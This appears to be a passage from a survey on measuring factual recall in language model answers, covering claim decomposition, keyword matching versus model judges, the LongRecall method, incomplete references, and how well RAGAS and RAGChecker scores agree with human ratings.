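In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) computed FActScore for 6,000 biographies, 500 from each of 12 language models, using seven methods of splitting the sentences into claims. The biographies and the checking method stayed the same. Across the seven methods, the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20 to 44, and the average score from 24.1% to 35.3%.

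Most of the spread in scores comes from one method, which built its claims from a grammatical parse and often garbled them. One of its claims about the mathematician John Nash was "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The other six methods gave average scores between 33.0% and 35.3%. The average was 33.0% with both the fewest and the most claims, so finer splitting didn't consistently raise or lower it, but individual models' scores did change. ChatGPT fell from 51.4% with the coarsest splitting to 48.2% with the finest, while the smaller model Alpaca 13B rose from 35.1% to 38.9%. GPT-4 ranked first under every method except the parse-based one, where ChatGPT ranked above it.

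In the same study, the worked examples in a prompt seemed to affect the list of facts more than the instruction did. Two prompts with different instructions and the same examples gave similar lists. Replacing the examples in a RAGAS prompt to suit a particular field may therefore also change how finely the judge splits text into facts.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether splitting makes verdicts more accurate. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) attributes this to a trade-off between gains in accuracy and the noise that splitting introduces. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change for GPT-4 as a checker and mixed results for specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that the benefit depends on the evidence. On one dataset, splitting raised F1 by about 0.06 when each sub-claim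 came with its own evidence, but made a negligible difference when each came with the evidence for the whole claim. On another dataset, where only evidence for the whole claim was available, splitting lowered F1 by about 0.07.

These results are a reason not to split a claim when the grader only needs a single true-or-false verdict. They are a weaker objection to fact recall, which splits the reference to give partial credit. Even if splitting didn't improve accuracy, a grader would still need a way to distinguish a response with three of the facts from a response with one.

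### Invented, missing and badly worded facts

Metropolitansky and Larson measured the quality of the lists directly. They compared their own extraction method, Claimify, with the earlier methods DnD and SAFE and with the method from *VERISCORE* (2024). All four ran on GPT-4o and processed the same 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. The researchers also used GPT-4o to judge the results, and they checked samples by hand.

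| Method | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the source | Checkable details covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% |

About one in nine of DnD's claims didn't follow from the source. Nearly all of VeriScore's claims did follow from it, but VeriScore missed 44% of the checkable details. Claimify did well on both measures, although its developers ran this test themselves, on one dataset.

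In a recall metric, an invented fact in the list lowers the highest score that a correct response can reach. Adding one to the Curie list would lower the example response's score from 1/4 to 1/5. Leaving a fact out of the list can raise a response's score. The example response never gives Curie's birth year, so if extraction missed that fact, recall would rise from 1/4 to 1/3.

Duplicates give some content extra weight. If the list included the chemistry prize twice, the response would score 2/5. Metropolitansky and Larson removed 452 exact duplicates from 73,681 claims (under 1%). Near-duplicates are harder to catch. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues found that some methods restated Nash's degrees several times, adding the university in one claim and the year in the next.

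Trivial facts raise almost every score, because any response on the topic contains them. "Curie won a prize" would also take the response to 2/5. The parse-based method turned a mention of "civil rights" into the trivial fact "Rights are civil". Few responses would state that, so it would probably lower recall instead.

Facts can also lose their context during extraction. *VERISCORE* gives an example in which FActScore's extraction step took "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty without naming him. Metropolitansky and Larson count missing context as a problem only if restoring it would change the verdict, which happened for about one claim in eight with each of the four methods. The rate may be lower for fact recall, since the judge compares two texts on the same question. But "She shared the prize" would still be ambiguous in an answer about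 Marie Curie, who won two Nobel Prizes.

*VetScore* (2026), which presents a metric for veterinary answers, reports more reassuring results. A manual check of 120 text segments found problems in 11. Five had slight changes in meaning, three were not fully split, two had unresolved references and one contained uninformative claims. None had invented or missing facts. Correcting these problems changed the scores of the affected segments by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120. Errors this small would hardly affect an average over many questions, but they could matter for a single answer with few facts.

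### Weighting facts by importance

Equal weights are a problem when the question asks for one fact in particular. A response to "How many planets are in the solar system?" could describe every planet without giving the number and miss only one fact on a long list.

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well recall detects such errors. A language model answered 6,733 questions, then produced two altered versions of each answer, one without the most important information and one with that information falsified. AutoNuggetizer scored all three versions, with GPT-4o as the judge.

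| Version of the answer | One right answer: all facts | One right answer: vital facts | Open-ended: all facts | Open-ended: vital facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.7% | 52.4% | 24.4% | 40.9% |
| Key information missing | 19.1% | 27.5% | 18.6% | 29.9% |
| Key information false | 23.5% | 36.7% | 23.2% | 37.9% |

For questions with one right answer, falsifying the key information lowered the all-facts score by 15% and the vital-facts score by 30%, so the vital label clearly helps there. On open-ended questions, such as requests for a biography, falsification barely changed either score, probably because it is unclear which fact is the most important.

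The drop for missing information is harder to interpret because the edits often removed more than the key fact. In an example about the Apache leader Geronimo, the edit removed the whole first sentence. On questions with one right answer, the average number of claims per response fell from 22.4 to 16.9. The falsified versions kept their length, so they make a cleaner comparison. However, the false Geronimo answer calls him Sioux and then, in the same sentence, Chiricahua Apache, so a judge could reasonably give it credit.

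The vital labels also look doubtful. Questions with one right answer had three vital facts on average, and 54% of the original responses did not fully support at least one of them. Some of those responses were presumably wrong, but GPT-4o probably also labels some facts vital that a user could do without. Finer weights would need their own justification. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues tried weights that fall steadily down the ranked list, but left them out of their main metrics because such weights assume that every fact matters more than the one below it.

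### Facts as questions and answers

A list can also store each fact as a question with one or more accepted answers. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Walden and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that builds such lists for long reports based on news in several languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarises each retrieved document and writes one to six question-answer pairs from the summary. An embedding model then finds questions that look alike, and a language model confirms which of them are paraphrases.

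The pipeline merges the paraphrases and pools their answers. "What is the Statue of Liberty's height?" and "How tall is the Statue of Liberty?" become one question that accepts both 305 feet and 93 metres, whereas a list of statements might count the height twice. A language model also assigns each question a rule, either OR (any one answer is enough) or AND (a response must give them all). For "Which Nobel Prizes did Marie Curie win?", AND would require both prizes, while OR would give full credit for either. The question counts as a single fact under both rules, so the format shows that the prizes were merged but not how much weight they should get.

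The last step picks 20 questions per topic. A classifier, trained on human-written questions as positive examples, ranks the candidates on 19 criteria, such as clarity and fit with the user's goal. The choice of questions affects the score, so a recall of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing which list was used. Li and colleagues scored the same reports with several lists and the same judge. Twenty questions picked at random from DoGMaTiQ's candidates gave consistently lower scores than the human-written lists, while lists from GINGER, another automatic system, gave consistently higher ones. DoGMaTiQ's own selection produced the scores and system rankings closest to those from the human-written lists, though scores on single topics still varied widely.

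### Fixing the list

Every list leaves something out. The Curie reference, for example, omits her death and her work on radiation. A pool of documents covers more, but Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues note that a response then has to match whatever those documents contain. The original answers to open-ended questions in their study covered only 24% of the listed facts, which does not mean they lacked three-quarters of what a reader needed.

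Even if the list of key facts has gaps, an evaluator can at least score every system against the same list. If a model extracts four facts from the Curie reference on one run and merges the two birth details into one fact on the next, the score of the response with only those details falls from 2/4 to 1/3, although neither the response nor the coverage check has changed. TREC uses the same list for all systems that answer a question. FactualCorrectness in RAGAS splits the reference again each time it scores a response, so two systems may be scored against different lists for the same question.

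Extracting the list once, saving it and publishing it with the scores removes this source of variation. It also makes human review practical, because a reviewer can check the list once and delete duplicate or invented facts before scoring. However, any error the reviewer misses will affect every later score in the same way, and developers can optimise for a published list.

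## Keyword matching and model judges tested on individual facts

Checking whether an answer covers each key fact can go wrong even when the list of facts is fixed. The check can use string matching or a judge model, and several studies have compared both methods with human labels on single answers or facts. Most of these studies use short answers, such as a name or a date, because people can label them quickly.

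### How keyword metrics count

*Exact match* scores a response 1 if it is identical to an accepted answer and 0 otherwise. Implementations usually ignore capitalization, punctuation and articles. *Alias match* also accepts alternative names, such as "U.S.A." for "United States of America". *Keyword presence* only requires the response to contain an accepted string.

The choice among these three methods can change how systems rank. El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues (2024) used all three to score eight small models on 8,920 legal questions in *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain*. In one setting, Mistral-7B came last under exact match, with 8% of its answers correct, and third under keyword presence, with 63%. Accepting aliases raised its exact-match score only to 11%, so its main problem was probably answering in sentences instead of bare names. But keyword presence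 can accept wrong answers. In one of the study's examples, the correct answer is "United States", and a response that wrongly names "the state of Louisiana, United States" passes because it contains that string.

Other metrics give partial credit. *Token F1* ignores word order and computes precision, recall and F1 over words instead of facts. *ROUGE* is a family of metrics from summarisation research. ROUGE-N counts shared runs of N words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. ROUGE gives every word equal weight, as *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, so "in" counts as much as "1911".

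The Curie response shows the drawback of this. For comparison, this false sentence swaps two years and two subjects in the reference answer: "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1903, shared the 1867 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics."

| Measure | Curie response | False sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Keyword presence (six keywords) | 2/6 | 6/6 |
| Token F1 | 0.38 | 1 |
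| ROUGE-2, share of the reference's word pairs | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| ROUGE-L, share of the reference's words | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Strict fact recall, by hand | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The false sentence gets only the birthplace right, but it contains every keyword and uses the same words as the reference. The Curie response has the same fact recall and contains no false statements, but it scores far below the false sentence on every partial-credit string metric. It shares nine words with the reference, and four are "in" or "and". "Prizes" doesn't match "prize", and "Polish-born" doesn't match "born".

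A longer list of aliases would help with some paraphrases but not with inferred facts such as the year 1911. *RENDER* (2026), which evaluates memory in language models, reports the same problem with its substring scorer, which penalised answers that gave dates in relative terms.

A judge model can match by meaning, but someone still has to decide how loose a match may be. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) counts "Migratory insects shift northward in spring" as a match for a finding that the latitude of monarch butterflies increases from March to August. String matching would miss this, and a strict entailment check would reject it because the general claim names neither the species nor the months. Under this looser standard, the study's judge agreed with manual assessment in 95% of cases.

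### The 2023 comparisons

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, collected 1,490 distinct answers that 12 systems gave to 301 questions. Two annotators, who could use a search engine, decided whether each answer was right, and a third settled their disagreements. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, answered without worked examples and scored 12.6% under exact match and 71.4% under human judgement.

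Exact match also ranked the systems in the wrong order. Kendall's tau with the human labels was 0.23 for exact match, 0.37 for token F1, and 0.75 for InstructGPT as the judge. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The annotators accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. About half of these reworded the reference. A fifth answered questions with several possible answers, and 15% were either more specific or less specific than the reference, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". For another 14%, the question was ambiguous or the reference was wrong. The judge model also rejected 149 of the 493.

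The judge also accepted 30 of the 47 wrong InstructGPT answers with content that the annotators could not trace to any source. These answers often made long, confident statements. GPT-4, used as the judge, accepted only 9 of them. Kamalloo and colleagues concluded that automated methods were unreliable on such answers, but GPT-4's better result suggests that much of the problem was the first judge's limited ability.

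Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, built a larger test called EVOUNA, with answers from five systems to almost 5,000 questions. The table shows how often, as a percentage, each grader agreed with the human labels on answers to questions from the Natural Questions benchmark. The string method required an exact match for FiD, an older system that gives short answers, and looked for keywords in the other systems' answers.

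| Answers from | String matching | GPT-3.5 as judge | Second human |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 89.7 | 93.6 | 96.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.8 | 84.1 | 96.8 |
| ChatGPT | 80.3 | 82.2 | 95.6 |
| GPT-4 | 82.5 | 80.9 | 96.6 |
| Bing Chat | 82.3 | 69.5 | 95.5 |

The judge did best on the short answers and worst on Bing Chat's, which had extra information and unusual formatting. These differences had little effect on keyword presence. The judge's agreement also varied widely with the prompt. On the Bing Chat answers, asking it to reason step by step raised agreement to 80.4%, while asking it to give reasons for its verdict lowered agreement to 55.6%.

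These figures are mainly of historical interest, since GPT-3.5 is several generations old, but they explain why some early researchers preferred string matching even for chatbot answers.

### Exact match against a newer judge

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models encode facts that they fail to state. They used about 1,700 questions, each asking for a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models, and needed a grader for all of them.

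Their judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a fairly small open model. Simple prompts didn't work well enough, so the researchers wrote a short decision procedure for each type of question. For questions about spouses, the judge checks that the reference names a person, then that the answer does, then whether both are the same person, and then double-checks a negative verdict. They labelled 1,080 answers by hand and weighted the results to represent the full set.

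In the table, *precision* is the share of credited answers that are correct, and *sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that the grader credits. Papers often call sensitivity "recall", but it measures the grader, whereas fact recall measures a response.

| Question about | Judge: precision | Judge: sensitivity | Exact match: precision | Exact match: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 96.4% | 100% | 100% | 19.5% |
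| Author | 94.0% | 100% | 100% | 35.0% |
| Manufacturer | 90.8% | 100% | 100% | 18.6% |
| Record label | 100% | 100% | 100% | 39.6% |

Exact match has perfect precision by definition here, because the study counted every exact match as correct. But it missed between 60% and 81% of the correct answers, so using it alone in this study of what models know would have labeled most correct answers as incorrect.

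The judge's overall accuracy was above 99.7% on every type of question, compared with 98.1% to 99.4% for exact match. Wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1, so even a grader that rejected everything would have been about 98% accurate. When correct answers are this rare, precision and sensitivity are much more informative than accuracy.

The sensitivity of 100% is uncertain. For the spouse questions, the researchers checked 135 of the 311,324 answers that the judge had rejected and found no mistakes. A sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of 2%, which would mean over 6,000 correct answers missed, compared with an estimated 3,400 correct answers in total. Gekhman and colleagues think the true sensitivity is slightly below 100%, which is plausible because most rejected answers presumably name a different person, but the sample is too small to establish it.

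*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) later compared a judge's verdicts with author-checked labels on 200 short answers in English, Korean, Japanese and Chinese, half of them accepted and half rejected. The judge disagreed with the labels on 14 answers, and in 13 of those cases it had rejected a correct answer. It rejected "1776" where the reference gave the full date, and "114,000" where the reference had 114,194. In two cases it seemed to require all of a person's aliases. Some of these verdicts are debatable, since a user may need the exact date or number, but an instruction about rounding and partial dates in the judge's prompt might have prevented several of them.

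### LongRecall: checking many facts in a long response

Fact recall usually involves several key facts and a response of a paragraph or more. Ardestani and colleagues tested the coverage check in this setting. Their method, LongRecall, has three stages:

1. *Fact extraction* splits the reference and the response into self-contained facts. Simple rules split lists, existing divisions into sentences or clauses stay as they are, and a language model replaces pronouns with names.
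2. *Candidate selection* finds the response facts most likely to cover a given reference fact. One filter compares the words and tolerates small differences in spelling. Another compares embeddings, to catch paraphrases such as "car" and "automobile".
3. *Entailment checking* asks a language model whether a candidate, or a small set of candidates together, entails the reference fact.

The method first runs the word filter and checks its candidates for entailment. If one passes, the reference fact counts as covered. Otherwise, the embedding filter proposes new candidates for the same check, and if none of those pass, the fact counts as missing. The method never gives the language model both complete lists at once.

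The researchers used three datasets. QAMPARI and RoMQA have questions whose answers are lists, with an average of 13 correct entries in QAMPARI and 108 in RoMQA. Each entry is a name with a supporting passage from Wikipedia. ExpertQA has questions from specialists in 32 fields, and its reference answers are paragraphs divided into claims. GPT-4o wrote the responses to the list questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those for ExpertQA.

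The researchers compared LongRecall with two simpler methods. The first, string matching, credited a list entry if its name appeared word for word in the response. For ExpertQA, it credited a claim if the longest string shared with a response fact was long enough relative to the claim. The second, a single-prompt judge, gave a language model all the reference and response facts at once and had it match them. The scores below are each grader's F1, which combines its precision and sensitivity in finding true matches. The standard sets have 900 cases and the hard sets have 300, which the researchers chose because the methods disagreed on them.

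| Method | QAMPARI | RoMQA | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Standard sets* | | | |
| String matching | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Single-prompt judge (Gemini) | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| LongRecall (Gemini) | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| LongRecall (Qwen) | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| *Hard sets* | | | |
| String matching | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Single-prompt judge (Gemini) | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| LongRecall (Gemini) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
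| LongRecall (Qwen) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

On the standard list questions, string matching beat the single-prompt judge by a wide margin. The judge found most true matches, with a sensitivity of 0.92 on QAMPARI and 0.85 on RoMQA. But its precision was 0.36 and 0.23, so most of the matches it reported were false. Ardestani and colleagues found that the judge often matched a reference fact to itself instead of to a fact in the response. If the reference listed Jean-Luc Godard and the response didn't, the judge could find "Jean-Luc Godard" in the prompt and count him as covered.

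This kind of error raises recall for every response, even very incomplete ones. RAGAS answer correctness also has the judge sort statements from both texts together, so the judge might make the same mistake. Ardestani and colleagues didn't test RAGAS, and their single-prompt judge was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model. Newer models may make the mistake less often. Checking one reference fact at a time against the response alone avoids the mistake.

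String matching did well on the standard lists because many names appear verbatim, but it did badly on the hard sets, where verbatim matches are rare. It can also count a name as correct when it appears in the wrong role. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which directors influenced European cinema, and the response mentions Godard only as an inspiration for someone else.

ExpertQA is the closest of the three datasets to ordinary explanatory answers. String matching found almost no matches on it. The best version of LongRecall had a precision of 0.74 and a sensitivity of 0.44, so it missed more than half of the true matches. Experts can phrase the same point in very different ways, which makes both the filters and the entailment check less reliable.

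The type of error depended on the model used in the last stage. Among the 50 hard cases examined per dataset, Gemini wrongly credited a fact in 28% on each dataset, for example by accepting a general statement where the reference gave a specific year. Qwen did so in 6% to 14%, but it rejected more valid paraphrases. Gemini would therefore tend to give higher recall scores than Qwen on the same responses. The filters lost a true match in 2% to 4% of cases.

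### How far to trust the LongRecall labels

Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, produced the labels behind these scores. The researchers checked its labels against human majority votes on 80 pairs of facts from QAMPARI and 80 from ExpertQA. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.87 on QAMPARI and 0.82 on ExpertQA (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The researchers did the human annotation themselves, and they did not run this check on RoMQA.

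Where people and models disagreed, the models were usually stricter. In one case, the models rejected a response that annotators had accepted because it correctly described where the town of Pittston is, but left out Luzerne County, which the reference mentioned. Labels from a strict model might favour a strict grader, which could explain part of Qwen's lead over Gemini.

The sensitivities are probably too high, because the researchers sampled only from facts that at least one of the methods had matched. A fact that was present in the response but that every method missed therefore counted against none of them. The researchers also tuned LongRecall's thresholds on 50 examples from each dataset, so results on other material will probably be somewhat worse.

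None of this changes the main finding for lists, where the gaps are large. But the difference between the two versions of LongRecall on ExpertQA (0.55 and 0.53) is too small to mean much.

### Correct answers that the reference leaves out

Better matching does not help when the reference answer is incomplete. To measure how often this affects short answers, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, drew 998 answers from EVOUNA and had annotators fact-check 400 of them without seeing the reference. They estimate that about 30% of the answers EVOUNA labels incorrect are correct, while only about 4% of those it labels correct are wrong.

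Earlier development work had found 26 correct answers that the reference-based labels marked as incorrect. Judge models given only the reference gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34 out of 1. When judges were also given retrieved facts, the averages were between 0.65 and 0.78.

Their own grader, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches the reference. If there is no match, it consults a short note that a model compiled from Wikipedia. The model saw only the question, so the answer couldn't influence the evidence. The judge fills in a fixed form, and a program turns most of the form into a score. A false statement about what was asked lowers the score even if the answer matches the reference. The graders compare as follows on the 384 answers that the annotators could label as correct or incorrect.

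| Grader | Average score lost on correct answers | Average score given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Token F1 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Keyword presence | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Yes-or-no judge with the reference only | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| FactForm | 0.08 | 0.07 |

FactForm recovers many correct answers but accepts wrong ones more often than the yes-or-no judge does. The yes-or-no judge was more accurate overall on answers that EVOUNA marks as correct, where the reference is usually adequate. FactForm also costs about four times as much, and Feng and colleagues say it may not be worth the expense when references are complete and up to date.

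The study covers only short English answers. In longer responses, a true detail that isn't in the reference lowers precision and F1 but not recall. Recall also falls when the reference is out of date, or when it includes one acceptable example and the response includes a different one. Rerunning the judge won't reveal these problems with the reference.

### When the choice of grader changes the conclusion

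These errors can mislead research on *unlearning*, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. Evaluators ask the model for the targeted facts and count a low score as success, so a metric that misses paraphrases can make a failed removal look successful.

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, compared ROUGE-L and a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge with human judgements on 360 queries. ROUGE-L agreed poorly with people, while the judge agreed almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced ROUGE with the judge on RWKU, an unlearning benchmark, both the gaps between methods and their ranking changed. They conclude that many unlearning methods work less well than earlier tests suggested. That conclusion rests only partly on the change of grader, because they also used a stricter test that counts a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every paraphrase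 of the question.

The opposite error also occurs. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) gives examples in which a model's answer is false but has nearly the same wording as the reference, and ROUGE-L scores it highly. The model then appears to still know something it has lost.

Feng and colleagues found that exact match and human labels gave opposite results when they were choosing a rule for adjusting a model's stated confidence in its answers. They compared the rules by the average squared gap between confidence and correctness. On 141 held-out answers, the chosen rules scored 0.239 better than the model's raw confidence under exact-match labels, but 0.103 worse under human labels. Exact match had rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so its errors all favoured rules that lowered confidence.

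The effect was much weaker on a new set of questions. The rule chosen with exact match was 0.017 worse than raw confidence under human labels, with an interval that included zero. The pilot still illustrates why a grader shouldn't be judged by its average error alone. Errors concentrated on one system can change which system wins, even when a larger number spread evenly across the systems would do little harm.

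### Where keyword matching is the better choice

Keyword matching suits facts such as product codes, case numbers and most proper names, which have one valid form or a few that an evaluator can list. On the TriviaQA part of EVOUNA, which consists of quiz questions, string matching agreed with the human labels on 90% to 92% of answers for each of the five systems. A model judge's tolerance for near misses is a disadvantage with product codes, because one wrong digit makes a code wrong.

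The strings need to be chosen carefully, because a plain search for "8 September 2010", an example from Wang and colleagues, misses a response containing "September 8, 2010". A *regular expression*, a pattern that describes a set of acceptable strings, can match both. Kamalloo and colleagues tried such patterns on 444 questions from the 2002 TREC evaluation. The patterns still underestimated accuracy by 9.9 percentage points on average, but they ranked seven systems in the same order as people did, except for two versions of InstructGPT.

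Another good reason to use keyword matching is that the same string search on the same response always gives the same result, even when that result is wrong. It doesn't depend on a model that a provider might update or withdraw. This is useful for automatic tests that run after every change to a product, where the developer mainly wants to know whether something has broken.

Cost is a weaker argument against model judges than it used to be. Feng and colleagues put the cost of a judge that sees only the reference at about $0.0008 per answer, or 80 cents for 1,000 answers. Long responses with many key facts cost more to judge, but the total is still small for most evaluations. It becomes a constraint for projects like that of Gekhman and colleagues, which used a thousand answers per question.

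They reduced the expense by running the judge only on answers that failed exact match. This is safe for short answers, because an answer identical to the reference is correct if the reference is. Skipping the judge whenever a keyword is present is riskier for long responses, because the false sentence about Curie would pass unchecked. LongRecall's design suits long responses better because it uses string matching to select passages to check, and a model then decides whether they contain the fact.

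## Agreement of RAGAS and similar libraries with human ratings

Even if a judge model matches individual facts correctly, its score for a whole response may be a poor measure of quality. To test the score, researchers usually ask people to rate a set of responses and then correlate those ratings with the metric. *Pearson's correlation* measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and *Spearman's correlation* compares only their order. Both are 1 for a perfect match and 0 for unrelated sets.

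A high correlation means that responses people rate highly also tend to get high scores from the metric, but those scores may still be wrong. If a judge credited half of the facts in every response, its recall scores would correlate perfectly with the true ones but be half as high. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of judge models in medicine, therefore advises interpreting correlation and agreement separately. It compares correlations between judges and experts from 13 studies, which range from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69.

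Correlations also depend on having responses of varying quality. *ragR* (2026), which brings RAGAS metrics to the programming language R, describes three experiments with 30 questions each. In two of them, the annotators rated every answer as fully relevant. The average RAGAS relevance scores were also high, at 0.95 and 0.88, but the correlation is undefined because the human ratings did not vary.

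People disagree with each other too, so even a perfect metric would not reach 1. In a study at the telecoms company Orange, Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, had two people rate the same responses, and their ratings correlated at 0.85. Brabant treats this as an estimate of the best that a metric could do. The true limit is probably somewhat higher, because he compares the metrics with the average of the two ratings, which is less noisy than either one. If the two raters are equally accurate and make independent errors, the limit is:

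√(2 × 0.85 ÷ (1 + 0.85)) ≈ 0.96

### Tests of answer correctness

Few studies have tested RAGAS answer correctness directly. The most informative is *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Oro, Granata and colleagues, 2024). It used 50 questions about books and 50 about films from NarrativeQA, an English dataset, and 50 questions about Italian asset management documents. A single system answered all of them, using GPT-4 Turbo to write the answers. Three annotators who knew the subject rated each answer from 1 to 5 and discussed their differences until they agreed on a score.

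The table shows Spearman correlations with the agreed scores. BEM is a small model trained to decide whether two answers to a question are equivalent. Answer relevance is the RAGAS metric that doesn't use a reference answer.

| Metric | Books | Films | Italian finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correctness, GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Answer correctness, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
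| BEM | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Answer relevance, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

On the English questions, answer correctness agreed well with human ratings whether the judge was GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 Turbo. The much smaller BEM model did slightly better on the books and slightly worse on the films. On the Italian questions, answer correctness was useless with GPT-3.5 and moderately good with GPT-4 Turbo. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.98 on the film questions but only 0.26 on the finance questions, so the finance scores depended heavily on the choice of judge.

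With 50 answers per set, the figures are imprecise. Rough 95% confidence intervals are 0.28 to 0.71 for the 0.53 and −0.23 to 0.33 for the 0.05. The gap between the judges is probably real, since they scored the same answers. It is less clear why the finance questions were harder. Oro and colleagues point to the more challenging and diverse content, but the finance set also differed in language and had longer, more conversational reference answers. The paper describes answer correctness as an F1 score and doesn't mention the embedding term, so Oro and colleagues may not have tested the default formula.

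In a later test with a larger sample, *RAGalyst* (2025) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.84 between RAGAS answer correctness and human ratings, compared with 0.87 for its own metric. The test used 500 sentence pairs from STS-B, a dataset in which people rated how similar two sentences are in meaning. This makes the result less relevant to correctness, because two sentences that differ only in a date can be similar even if only one is correct.

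*Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) found that factual correctness and faithfulness were good indicators of whether experts considered a response correct, and that the two worked better together. The study predates the separate FactualCorrectness metric, so "factual correctness" presumably refers to the F1 part of answer correctness.

*RAGXplain* (2025) describes answer correctness and other metrics as empirically validated, but it cites RAGAS figures only for faithfulness (0.95), answer relevance (0.78) and context relevance (0.70). Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) object in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* that those figures come from a validation with only two annotators.

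### Brabant's study and question difficulty

Brabant's study is more recent and covers more libraries. Orange employees wrote 96 questions in French about the company's internal documents, with reference answers and the passages that support them. For 15 questions the documents contained no answer, and the right response was to say so. A retrieval system answered the questions, using GPT-3.5 to write the answers. Brabant then scored the results with metrics from the RAGAS, RAGChecker, DeepEval and Opik evaluation libraries.

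The two raters used one scale for several qualities:

- 5: factual and relevant, with the right amount of detail
- 4: factual, but with useful information missing or too much unimportant information
- 3: partially correct, or "I don't know" when the reference has the answer
- 2: factually incorrect
- 1: off-topic

This scale differs from fact recall. An unnecessary "I don't know" gets a better rating than a wrong answer, although both have a recall of zero. A correct response that misses useful facts loses only one point, no matter how many it misses.

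RAGChecker's metrics, especially recall, correlated very strongly with the average ratings. METEOR, a machine translation metric that matches words, including synonyms and words with the same stem, did surprisingly well. The hallucination and faithfulness metrics correlated weakly, as Brabant expected, because they don't use the reference answer. Opik's moderation metric, which is designed to detect harmful content, didn't correlate with the ratings at all.

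The French original, *Évaluation de métriques de RAG dans un contexte applicatif*, evaluates RAGAS metrics including factual correctness in three modes, but not answer correctness. Brabant plots most correlations in charts without exact values, and he doesn't discuss the factual correctness results. Orange's *Evaluation of RAG Metrics in an Application Context* says that the raw scores and analysis code are public, so others can calculate the exact correlations. The confidence intervals are wide; with 96 responses, for example, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval from about 0.58 to 0.79.

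Brabant's main objection to his own method is that it can't separate the quality of a response from the difficulty of the question. Suppose people rate system A's responses to an easy, a medium and a hard question 5, 4 and 2, and system B's 4, 3 and 1. A metric that ignores the responses and scores the three questions 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 correlates perfectly with the ratings of each system. But it gives both systems an average of 0.63, so it is useless for choosing between them.

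Brabant's results include a possible case of this. RAGChecker's *claim recall* is the share of the reference answer's claims that the retrieved passages contain. It measures retrieval and doesn't use the response, yet it correlated with the ratings of the responses at close to 0.7. A simpler measure of retrieval, the share of words from the supporting passages that the system retrieved, correlated at only 0.35. Brabant doubts that retrieval quality alone explains the higher figure and suggests that claim recall also captures how easy the question is, or how easy the answer is to extract from the passages.

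Part of the difference may arise simply because claim recall counts a fact whichever document states it, while the word measure credits only particular passages. Claim recall may therefore just be the better measure of retrieval. Data from one system can't settle this, and the same doubt applies to the strong result for RAGChecker's response recall and to the correlations that Oro and colleagues found.

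### Comparing two responses to the same question

Ru and colleagues tested RAGChecker by comparing pairs of responses to the same question. This design controls for question difficulty, because a metric that tracks only difficulty gives both responses the same score. They compared all 28 possible pairs of eight systems, using one question per pair in each of ten subject areas, for a total of 280 comparisons.

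Two annotators compared each pair of responses on correctness, completeness and overall quality. They chose from five options, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", which the researchers converted to numbers from −2 to 2. For each metric, the researchers correlated the difference between the two responses' scores with the human preference. Llama 3 70B was the judge for every metric that could use it. The table shows Pearson correlations.

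| Metric | Correctness | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGChecker | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
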